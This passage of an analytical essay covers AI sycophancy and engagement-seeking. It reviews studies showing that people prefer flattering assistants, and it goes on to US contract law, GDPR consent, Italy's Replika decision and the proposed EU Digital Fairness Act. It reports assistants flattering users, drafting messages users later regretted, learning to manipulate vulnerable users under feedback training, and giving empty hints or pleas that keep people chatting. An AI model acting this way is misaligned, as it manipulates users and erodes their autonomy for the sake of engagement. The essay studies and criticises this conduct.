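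The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't simply take their side. After eight rounds, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

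A company that trained on approval would therefore have rewarded the sycophantic model. Training on return visits might have rewarded it too, although participants reported only their intentions, which people don't always follow. The model may have been right about some of the quarrels, since the researchers heard only one side of each. But people liked it for making them surer of themselves, even though it lacked the information to judge whether they were right.

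In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans each to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and one that challenged them. Participants weren't told which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random.

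In another part of the research, 228 people rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem. Those who imagined talking to someone close to them cared much more about emotional support and validation than those who imagined talking to an AI. This doesn't show that the 500 people who chose an assistant picked something they had said they didn't want, because they weren't the people who gave these ratings. Someone can also value sympathy most from her sister and still enjoy getting it from an assistant.

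The choice is quite good evidence of preference, because people had tried all three assistants and chose actively. Mara has never made such a choice. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A person who wants company after a bad day could reasonably choose an assistant because it understands them and is easy to talk to.

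They couldn't know after a few minutes how weeks of such conversations would affect them. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with an assistant. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

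They also felt increasingly understood by their assistant, whereas participants in the UK trials by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood by theirs as the weeks went on. The assistants behaved differently and the studies asked different questions, so both results could be right. But it is too early to say how people's feelings towards a flattering assistant develop over time.

### Thumbs-up for conversations people may regret

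These experiments used assistants that researchers had set up to flatter people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked instead at 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. They searched for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. They usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

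Even the most common severe risk, distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Risks were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seemed to send these messages as written, and some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

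The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This is unsurprising, because someone who asks for a message to her ex and gets a good one has good reason to give it a thumbs-up, and she does so before she finds out how her ex reacts.

These ratings may not all be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may have a lasting desire to defer to an assistant, and they don't regard deferring as harmful in itself. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, if users are more likely to give a thumbs-up when they are handing over a decision they may later regret, a company shouldn't treat that rating as an endorsement of how the assistant treated them.

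Replacing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a reward model may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly, and it still sometimes gave the more disempowering reply the higher score.

Claude has also given users sycophantic replies. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, exceptionally high rates compared with other topics. These figures don't prove that training on approval caused the sycophancy, because a model can also learn flattery from its initial training text, and some users push for agreement until they get it. None of this research shows a deployed assistant singling out a few vulnerable users, as the one trained on simulated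 users did.

### What developers promise and what they earn

Developers now say they don't want assistants that merely please people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ruled out using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged there that the models people were using did not yet fully follow the spec.

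OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company uses "human agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an OpenAI passage that bears directly on Mara's case. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it and help her think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she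 has already made.

That is a sensible rule for companies too. Mara's provider may predict, perhaps correctly, that she would agree to the hints if asked, but under OpenAI's standard for its models, that prediction doesn't count as her agreement.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a friend because she adds something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. The constitution also accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Mowshowitz notes a difference in style, with Anthropic emphasising character and OpenAI relying more on principles and rules. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance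 in hard cases.

A bigger limitation is that both documents describe how a model should behave but don't determine which metrics a company uses to choose between two versions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company still launched the sycophantic update because users liked it.

In August 2025, OpenAI argued that its goals were aligned with its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to stay subscribed. This argument is reasonable for subscribers, who can cancel if the assistant wastes their time. But most users don't subscribe, and now that ChatGPT shows ads, a free user's long, aimless conversation can earn the company more than a short, useful one. OpenAI says it doesn't judge success by time spent, but it has cited total time spent as a sign of ChatGPT's momentum.

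So the subscription argument can't show that OpenAI has no reason to prolong conversations.

### Why return visits still count for something

The developers' best argument is that people come back to useful things. If Mara's assistant kept getting her appointments wrong, she would soon go back to a paper diary. Most people use assistants for practical tasks, such as searching for information, and they often find out quickly whether an answer was any good. If users are leaving in large numbers, the developer should probably assume that something is wrong with the product.

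Return visits also have advantages over thumbs-up ratings and conversation length. Mara can press a thumbs-up before she knows whether her plan works, but when she returns the next evening, she has at least tried it. A long conversation may mean that she enjoyed it or that the assistant needed many attempts to understand her. OpenAI says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

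So retention is reasonable evidence that an assistant is worth having, but weaker evidence for any particular thing it does. Suppose one version of Mara's assistant ends the conversation when she says goodnight and another offers an empty hint. If slightly more people return to the version with hints, they might like being kept talking, be curious, or have got into the habit of staying up late with it. The company would need to find out which before claiming that users prefer the hints.

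Continued use is even harder to interpret as approval on companion apps, where attachment can bring people back whether or not they are glad of it. Tom cancels every week, but he still appears as a loyal customer in the company's monthly figures.

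## Consent by use in contract and data protection law

Tom's renewals are poor evidence that he approves of his AI companion, but they may still bind him to its maker's terms. In American contract law, people can accept terms by using a service, even without reading them. Under European data protection law, which is stricter, a company can't treat someone's use of a service as consent to what it does with their data.

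### Clicks, buttons and links

Two parties make a contract when each shows the other that it agrees, in words or by conduct. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a person can agree by her conduct if she intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may take it as agreement. This rule is easier to meet than Raz's test for consent, because Mara needn't believe that she is granting anything.

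Lawyers sort the ways of agreeing online into types:

- In a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button that says she agrees. Courts routinely enforce these. They usually also enforce the stricter scrollwrap, which makes her scroll through all the terms first.
- In a sign-in wrap, the page links to the terms and tells the user that some other action, such as signing up, means she accepts them. Whether this works depends on the page.
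- In a browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link somewhere on the site, and the company claims that anyone who uses the site has agreed. Courts consistently decline to enforce these.

The best-known early case is Specht v. Netscape (2002). People who had downloaded a free program from Netscape sued the company, alleging that the program reported their downloads back to it. Netscape replied that they had agreed to terms requiring them to take disputes to a private arbitrator. But the link to those terms was below the download button, where users would see it only if they scrolled down. A federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonable person wouldn't have known the terms existed, so downloading the program didn't show agreement to them.

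In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that a customer hadn't accepted a website's terms by placing an order. Kevin Nguyen had ordered two tablets from Barnes & Noble's website in 2011, and the company cancelled the order. Every page had a link to the terms at the bottom, close to the buttons he pressed to check out. The court said this wasn't enough, because he was never told that buying a tablet meant accepting the terms.

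In Berman v. Freedom Financial (2022), the same court settled on a two-part test. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must then do something that unambiguously shows she accepts them. Pressing a button counts only if the page tells her that pressing it means agreeing. The websites in Berman failed both parts of the test because the notice was in tiny grey type and the button said only "Continue".

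Katherine Chabolla's case shows how strictly a court can apply this test. In January 2020 she bought a month of gym classes from ClassPass for $39, with renewal at $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and started again about a year later. She sued over the new charges, and ClassPass answered that she had agreed to arbitration when she signed up. She had passed three screens, each with a small link to the terms:

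| Screen | What the notice said would count as agreeing | Button she pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook" | "Continue" |
| 2 | "Signing up" | "Continue" |
| 3 | Nothing specific, just "I agree" | "Redeem now" |

Two of the three judges held that none of these screens bound her. On the first, the notice was below a Facebook button, and she had no reason to look past it. On the second, ClassPass did not tell her that clicking "Continue" would sign her up. On the third, a line about gift cards made "Redeem now" even more confusing. The judges added that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one," so the screens did not bind her when taken together either.

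Judge Jay Bybee disagreed, noting that Chabolla had entered her card number, knew the price, knew that the membership would renew and had gone past three notices. He warned that the ruling would force companies to redo sign-up pages of a kind the court had already approved. Chabolla surely knew she was buying something, but in this appeal ClassPass was trying to enforce an arbitration clause on a page she never had to open.

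Parts of the law are still unsettled. The Ninth Circuit followed Chabolla less than two months later in a case against the website JustAnswer, but one judge urged it to find a "more sensical approach", according to the law firm Fenwick in *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. ClassPass won a later case against another customer, who had used a different sign-up screen with a clearer heading and had logged in through Facebook, as the law professor Eric Goldman reports in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?* (2026). In an earlier post, *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025), Goldman calls all the "wrap" labels "trash", because courts end up asking about notice and agreement anyway.

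An AI company can easily pass the test by putting a readable sentence next to the sign-up button, saying that pressing the button means accepting the terms. Mara's intention to keep using her account also helps the company. Courts think people should expect terms in a continuing relationship, and the Ninth Circuit has held players of a mobile game to terms they accepted by tapping "Play". So her click on the first day probably made a contract, whether or not she read the terms.

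### What the assistants' terms cover

The major providers treat use of their services, as well as a click, as agreement to their terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January, include the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have nearly the same sentence, with "accessing" in place of "using". The version for European consumers binds people who agree to it or, "in the absence of such agreement", people who use the service.

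If Mara lives in the United States and uses ChatGPT, under these terms she gives up the right to a jury trial and to join a class action, unless she opts out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account. OpenAI limits its liability to her to $100 or what she paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. It may also use her conversations to improve its services, although she can opt out of having them used to train its models.

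If Mara lived in Germany, the same evening's use would commit her to much less. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, she could sue in her local courts under her local law, and the $100 limit would apply only to business use. She could also withdraw from the terms within 14 days of accepting them. She negotiates nothing in either case, and most of the difference comes from the consumer law where she lives, which a company can't remove by having her click to accept its terms.

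The terms also don't mention attempts to keep users talking after they say goodnight, which matter most in her case. OpenAI warns users that the answers may be wrong or offensive, but it doesn't ask them to accept such attempts. Both companies reserve the right to change their services, and a provider could argue that this covers a change in how the assistant talks. That argument might defeat a claim for breach of contract, but it would be a stretch to read the clause as permission to mislead her about Thursday.

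Accepting a company's terms does not mean accepting everything the company publishes. For example, OpenAI tells users that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms".

### When the terms change

Continued use matters most when a company changes its terms, because the user may simply carry on as before. In the leading case, Joe Douglas had a contract for long-distance calls, and Talk America took over the service. It posted new terms on its website, including extra charges and an arbitration clause, and Douglas kept making calls for four years without knowing about them. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the new terms didn't bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to their contract. The court said that even if his continued use could count as agreement, it could do so only after he had received proper notice.

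OpenAI's terms partly reflect this. The company promises 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that seriously disadvantage users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. In *Where can I find your Terms of Service?*, the French company Mistral describes a similar policy of giving 30 days' notice of substantial changes. Under Anthropic's broader American terms, anyone who continues to access the service after the company posts new terms "or otherwise" gives notice has agreed to them. A court that followed the Douglas case might not accept posting alone, though it could treat Mara differently if she had agreed at the start that the terms could change in this way.

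If Mara's provider emails her a clear summary of a change, and a month later she answers a question about her dentist, an American court could well hold that she accepted the change, even though she wasn't thinking about it when she answered. All three companies tell users who disagree with a change to stop using the service.

OpenAI makes one exception, for updates to its arbitration terms. Users can refuse an update within 30 days after it takes effect, keep using ChatGPT and stay on the last terms they accepted. So a company can let people refuse a change and keep the product, at least when the change is a legal one, though letting each user keep an old model would cost much more.

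### A clear yes to data use

Under Article 4(11) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a statement or "a clear affirmative action".

Article 7 adds that the company must be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must keep the request clearly separate. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. When a court judges whether someone consented freely, it must pay close attention to whether the company provided the service only if she agreed to a use of her data that the service didn't need.

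Under Recital 32, one of the regulation's introductory notes, ticking a box or choosing a setting counts as an action, but "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" does not.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2019 in a case about Planet49, which ran an online lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place advertising cookies on players' devices. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because nobody could tell whether a player had decided to leave it ticked or had never noticed it. Pressing the entry button wasn't consent to the cookies either, because players pressed it to enter the lottery.

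The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in its 2020 guidelines that continuing to use a website normally doesn't signal agreement to data processing. Scrolling and swiping don't qualify under any circumstances, because they look the same as everything else people do on a page. The same reasoning applies to Mara's messages, which are about her plans, not her data. The board would accept an unusual gesture, such as turning a phone in a figure of eight, if the company had clearly explained what the gesture meant. A company could therefore obtain consent inside a chat if it asked Mara a separate question and she answered it.

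If a company later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it can't announce the change and treat continued use as agreement, as it might with a change to its terms. Where it relies on consent, it has to ask again.

### Using data without consent

Article 6 lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and consent is only one of them, so an assistant does not necessarily need Mara's consent for each reply.

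Another ground is that the company needs the data to carry out a contract with her. Her use matters here only because she asked for something, such as a plan for Thursday, that the provider can't supply without processing her message. In the Data Protection Board's view, providing a service usually doesn't require keeping detailed records of how people engage with it, or using their data to improve it. So the contract covers answering Mara, but probably not counting her sixteen late exchanges to see which hints work.

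For training and measurement, a provider may cite its "legitimate interests". It must show that its interest is genuine, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the user's interests and rights don't outweigh its own. Her use matters here too, because her relationship with the company affects what she can reasonably expect it to do. But she hasn't permitted anything, and she has a right to object.

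This explains why providers can let people opt out instead of requiring them to opt in. When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats in 2025, the summary attached to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) said users could "opt in", but Anthropic's terms allow it to train on their conversations "unless you opt out". The difference matters for anyone who leaves the setting alone. If a company relied on consent in Europe, a switch that was already on would fail for the same reason as Planet49's box. An opt-out could be enough if the company relied on legitimate interests and met the rest of that test.

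Opting out also has an exception that users could easily miss. Anthropic may still train on a conversation if the user rates a reply in it. If Mara turned training off in January but gave her list a thumbs-up in March, Anthropic could train on the conversation containing that list.

Companion apps have a harder time justifying their use of personal data because people tell them about their health, religion and sex lives. Article 9 of the GDPR gives such data extra protection, so legitimate interests aren't enough to use it, and a company will often need explicit consent. In a report, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, question how much consent can justify when conversations are this intimate and some users are vulnerable.

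### California's definition

California's privacy statute defines consent much as the GDPR does. Under the statute, accepting broad terms of use that mix a description of data processing with unrelated matters isn't consent, and neither is hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of content. The statute also excludes agreement obtained through dark patterns, which it defines as interfaces that substantially subvert or impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, an interface can be a dark pattern even if nobody intended it to be one.

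That last rule could matter a great deal for assistants, which may say things their makers didn't plan. Suppose Tom's AI companion tells him that it will forget him unless he lets the company share his chats, and he agrees. If the plea counts as a dark pattern, his agreement isn't consent under the statute. A court would first have to decide whether a sentence in a conversation is part of an "interface".

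California's definition applies less widely than the European one because companies there need consent only in particular situations. For adults' data, the state mostly lets them collect and use what they like until someone tells them to stop selling or sharing it. Still, Chabolla was also a case under California law, so in the same state, a click on a well-designed sign-up page can bind Mara to a company's terms without counting as consent to the data use they describe.

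### The decision against Replika's maker

The clearest test of these rules on a companion app so far is Italy's case against Luka, the company behind Replika. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally stopped Luka from processing the data of people in Italy through the app. It published its full findings in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The published text omits the penalty, but the EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* gives it as €5 million.

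Luka had told the authority that it relied on its contract with users to run the chats and on legitimate interests to develop its model. For development, it used people's reactions to replies (such as "love" or "meaningless"), their ratings of whole conversations and short snippets of what they had written, after removing anything that identified them. The authority found that Luka hadn't identified these grounds by 2 February 2023, and didn't decide whether they were valid. The privacy policy at the time said that Luka used data when the service required it, when users had consented or when the law otherwise allowed it, but didn't link any of these to a particular use. It gave no ground for developing the model.

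The Garante found that Luka hadn't worked out and told people which legal ground it was using, so the decision isn't a ruling that Replika's users failed to consent. It left whether the grounds were valid to a separate inquiry. Some accounts go further than the decision does. For example, *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes the case as one about a lack of valid, informed consent.

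Luka's old policy contained a consent-by-use clause that began, "By using our services or providing us with any information, you consent", and went on to cover the transfer of data to the United States. The authority objected that this was misleading, because Luka itself maintained that no such transfer took place in the legal sense. The authority therefore did not have to decide whether using an app could be consent.

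Luka went further on sensitive data, arguing that users give explicit consent by sharing it spontaneously. The authority had raised Article 9 in 2023 but left it out of its final charges, so it never addressed this argument. The argument looks weak, because someone who tells an AI companion that he is depressed has not said what the company may do with that information.

The findings on minors were more definite. Luka said Replika was for adults, yet until February 2023 it asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It didn't block people who said they were children. Luka then added an age check, but the authority found that users could change their date of birth afterwards, or avoid a 24-hour wait by browsing in private mode and giving a different email address.

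The authority dropped a related charge about children's consent, reasoning that Luka didn't need a legal ground for processing minors' data because it didn't offer Replika to them. This reasoning is a little strange, since the authority had just found that Luka was processing children's data. A contract wouldn't have helped Luka either, because minors can't enter into binding contracts under Italian law, as the IAPP explains in *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*. A fourteen-year-old could therefore have used Replika every day for a year without making an agreement that an Italian court would recognise.

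Luka never replied to the formal charges, so the authority reached these conclusions without hearing a defence. The case was still under appeal in May 2026.

### Why the two laws differ

The same behaviour can have quite different effects under the two laws:

| What Mara does | Does it bind her to terms in the US? | Is it consent to data use under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks "I agree to the terms" | Usually | No, if the data use is buried in the terms |
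| Uses a site with a link at the bottom | Usually not | No |
| Keeps chatting after clear notice of a change | Often | No |
| Turns on a setting that explains the data use | Possibly, if told that it means accepting terms | Yes, if she is free to refuse |

Contract law goes by what people appear to agree to, because the other side can't read their minds and needs to know whether they have agreed. A company with a billion users can't negotiate with each of them, and many people would rather start using the assistant than discuss contract terms such as arbitration. Courts expect the company to give clear notice because it designs the page and because its customers vary widely in how well they understand websites. Courts accept that hardly anyone reads the terms, however clear the notice, because otherwise people could get out of any contract they hadn't bothered to read.

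The GDPR can use a stricter definition of consent because a company without consent may have another legal ground for processing personal data. If consent were the only ground, an assistant would have to ask permission before it could answer a question. European law also treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, which is another reason not to let people give it up by accident. And people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If Mara could consent by chatting, it is hard to see how she could withdraw except by never chatting again.

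A drawback of the strict rule is that people get tired of being asked. Web users in Europe have clicked away hundreds of cookie banners, and the Data Protection Board admits that people tire of them and stop reading. A tired click may be no better a sign of what someone wants than another evening of use. But a website asks on a first visit, when the visitor wants to get to the page. Mara uses her assistant every day, so its provider could ask her just once, at a better time, such as breakfast.

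## Continued use in consumer protection and liability law

Contract and data protection law deal with whether Mara agreed to something, while consumer protection law deals more with how the company got her to do what she did. If continuing to use an app is a decision that a company can unfairly distort, the company can't use that decision to prove it did nothing wrong, just as a shop accused of misleading customers can't defend itself by showing that they bought the product.

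### Staying as a decision

Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has protected consumers' "transactional decisions", which are their choices about whether and how to buy something, pay for it, keep it or use their rights under a contract. The EU's Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In a 2013 case about a supermarket that had advertised a cheap laptop, it held that even going into a shop counts, because people go in to buy things.

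Continued use of a free app is a harder case because nobody buys anything. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission took the view that continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, counts too. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and some lawyers read the directive more narrowly. According to *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, urging users to stay online longer than they intended isn't directly seen as a negative influence on their economic behaviour. Addictive features can still be unfair, according to the guide, but only after an assessment of the individual case.

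Article 3(3) of the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would clarify that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain this provision in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and welcome it as a way of putting existing interpretations into the legislation.

The law would then protect Mara's decision to reply at 9:11, though it wouldn't prohibit all influence on it. Under the directive, a practice distorts people's behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Asking "Do you need to leave by eight to make the dentist?" may keep Mara talking, but it helps her decide, whereas an empty hint about Thursday keeps her talking by misinforming her.

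The test also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the practice. Mara's long evenings don't provide that comparison, because all of them included the hints. But a company could test hints against plain goodbyes on its own assistant, as the researchers did with Jessie. If it found that the hints made no difference, it would have a good defence, though it would also have little reason to keep them.

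### What the Digital Fairness Act would cover

The 2005 directive dates from before the "attention economy", according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The new rules would cover ordinary shops as well as online businesses, and would bind any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based, including American companies that offer AI assistants there.

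Article 10 would ban companies from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks, and exempts practices covered by other EU laws. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model.

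So a company that offers an assistant would have to obey Article 10. It is less clear whether the article covers the assistant's replies. A company could argue that an interface consists of buttons and menus, while the replies are the service. The better reading is probably that the replies are part of how a company operates a chat window, since the window contains little else. Parliament could settle the question by adding a few words to the article.

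The proposal also has a blacklist of ten practices that would be unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that they changed anyone's behaviour. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian report on a leaked draft, lists all ten. Most are about shopping, such as false claims that a product is running out, but some could apply to a conversation:

- pressing consumers constantly to change a choice they have already made
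- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
- making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up
- sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user

If Tom cancels his subscription and his companion pleads with him five times to come back, the first item seems to fit, though a single plea is a harder case. The last item is odd when applied to companions. "Lena misses you" is misleading if Lena is a stranger whom a dating site invented. If Lena is Tom's companion, nobody misses him, but the app really has sent him a message from her.

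Article 17 covers addictive features, which can encourage compulsive or excessive use. These include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions", according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies would mostly have to let users switch such features off. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the duty covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and those that it could reasonably foresee would do so. A company therefore couldn't escape the duty just by showing that its assistant's behaviour came from training and wasn't deliberately designed.

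For Mara, it matters which AI interactions Article 17 covers. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), summarising press reports of the leaked draft, describes AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. That description fits Tom's companion. Mara's planner doesn't pretend to be her friend, so its hints might fall outside the rule even if they keep her up just as late.

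| Proposed rule | Mara's planner | Tom's companion |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use is a transactional decision | Covered | Covered |
| No manipulative interfaces | Covered, if the interface includes replies | Covered, if the interface includes replies |
| Blacklist | One empty hint probably isn't on it | Repeated pleas after he cancels may be |
| Off switch for addictive features | Unclear | Probably covered |

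Other parts of the proposal would help Tom and Ines more directly. Companies would need a user's active acceptance to turn a free trial into a paid plan, and they would have to send reminders before renewals and let people cancel online in a few clicks. Ines's third annual renewal would still go through if she ignored the reminder, but her silence would be slightly better evidence of consent because she had received one.

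Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. This ban could be useful if an AI companion responded to an attempt to use the off switch with messages urging the user not to press it.

All this is still a proposal. When the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it on 12 November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position, and either may change it. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. In the most widespread cases, companies could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover under an enforcement reform separate from the act (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

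### The off switch and its critics

The Commission considered having companies turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the Commission's proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. She expects companies to make the controls annoying and users to blame the law, as happened with cookie banners.

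She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until a user opts in. This is weak evidence of what users in general want, because people who answer EU consultations and already want action are unlikely to be representative. The evidence on defaults is a better reason for concern, since people are probably no more likely to change a chatbot's settings than to join a savings plan.

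The off switch could even revive the argument that use implies consent. A company that now says Mara could have closed the app could instead say she could have turned the feature off. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the switch should never become a defence for manipulation, and she wants the text to clarify whether a feature can break Article 10 even when users can turn it off. Such a feature should surely still count as a breach, just as a shop that lets customers opt out of false price labels is still using false price labels.

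Industry groups object to the whole category of addictive design. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls it "made-up", arguing that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause one. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but the rule doesn't need one, because a feature can lead people to do more of something than they want without making them ill. The complaint about vague words is better, since nobody has said how many messages are excessive, and a regulator who picks a number will be wrong about many people. But this is a stronger objection to a ban than to a switch, which lets each user decide how much is too much. The regulator then only has to decide which features need switches. The test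 that Allcott and colleagues proposed, whether people would choose in advance to do without the feature, would help with that.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argued before the proposal came out that existing law already covers addictive features and that authorities should enforce it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the doubt among lawyers about whether staying online is a transactional decision at all. According to 东方财富网, the German government also objected to the plan in October because it preferred to amend the existing directives and thought the need for a regulation hadn't been sufficiently shown. The think tank CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) took a middle position and recommended careful drafting so that people don't lose the benefits of potentially addictive features. Mara would presumably want to switch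 off the empty hints and keep the question about the dentist, which she couldn't do with a single switch marked "follow-up questions".

In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that consumers would gain €13.7 billion a year, including the value of the time they would save, and that compliance would cost companies €678 million a year. This comparison depends on how much of people's time online the Commission counts as a loss, and a company may report some of those same hours as a sign of success.

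Critics also disagree about whether the proposal protects people who are easily influenced. The old directive judged some practices from the standpoint of people who were vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. The new wording adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance", but only if it is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues see this as progress, because anyone can become vulnerable through circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is unconvinced, because loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to pressure. Someone who downloads a companion app after a divorce might qualify as vulnerable, but someone who is simply tired almost certainly wouldn't, even though a hint may work best on them then.

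### Children, and the AI Act's higher bar

Two months before proposing the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. The plans include keeping children under 13 off social media and requiring companies to make their platforms safe for minors (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act leaves the question of how companies should check users' ages to the KIDS Act.

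Limits on children's use rest on a simpler argument than limits on adults' use. Few people think a twelve-year-old consents to anything by using a companion app every day, so a legislator who overrides her choice doesn't have to explain why that choice isn't really her own.

The EU already has one law aimed at manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or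 social or economic situation, and it has the same harm threshold.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the word "purposefully" does not excuse a company whose model learned to manipulate by itself. The Commission accepts that a system can pick up manipulative techniques its provider never intended, for example when training on human feedback rewards them. This happened to the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users.

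Most assistants fall outside the ban because they don't meet its harm threshold. Mara's empty hint may meet the first three conditions, but losing an hour's sleep isn't significant harm. A companion that persuades a depressed user to stop seeing his friends for a year could meet all four. Even then, someone has to show that the companion caused the harm, and the studies of heavy users haven't shown that.

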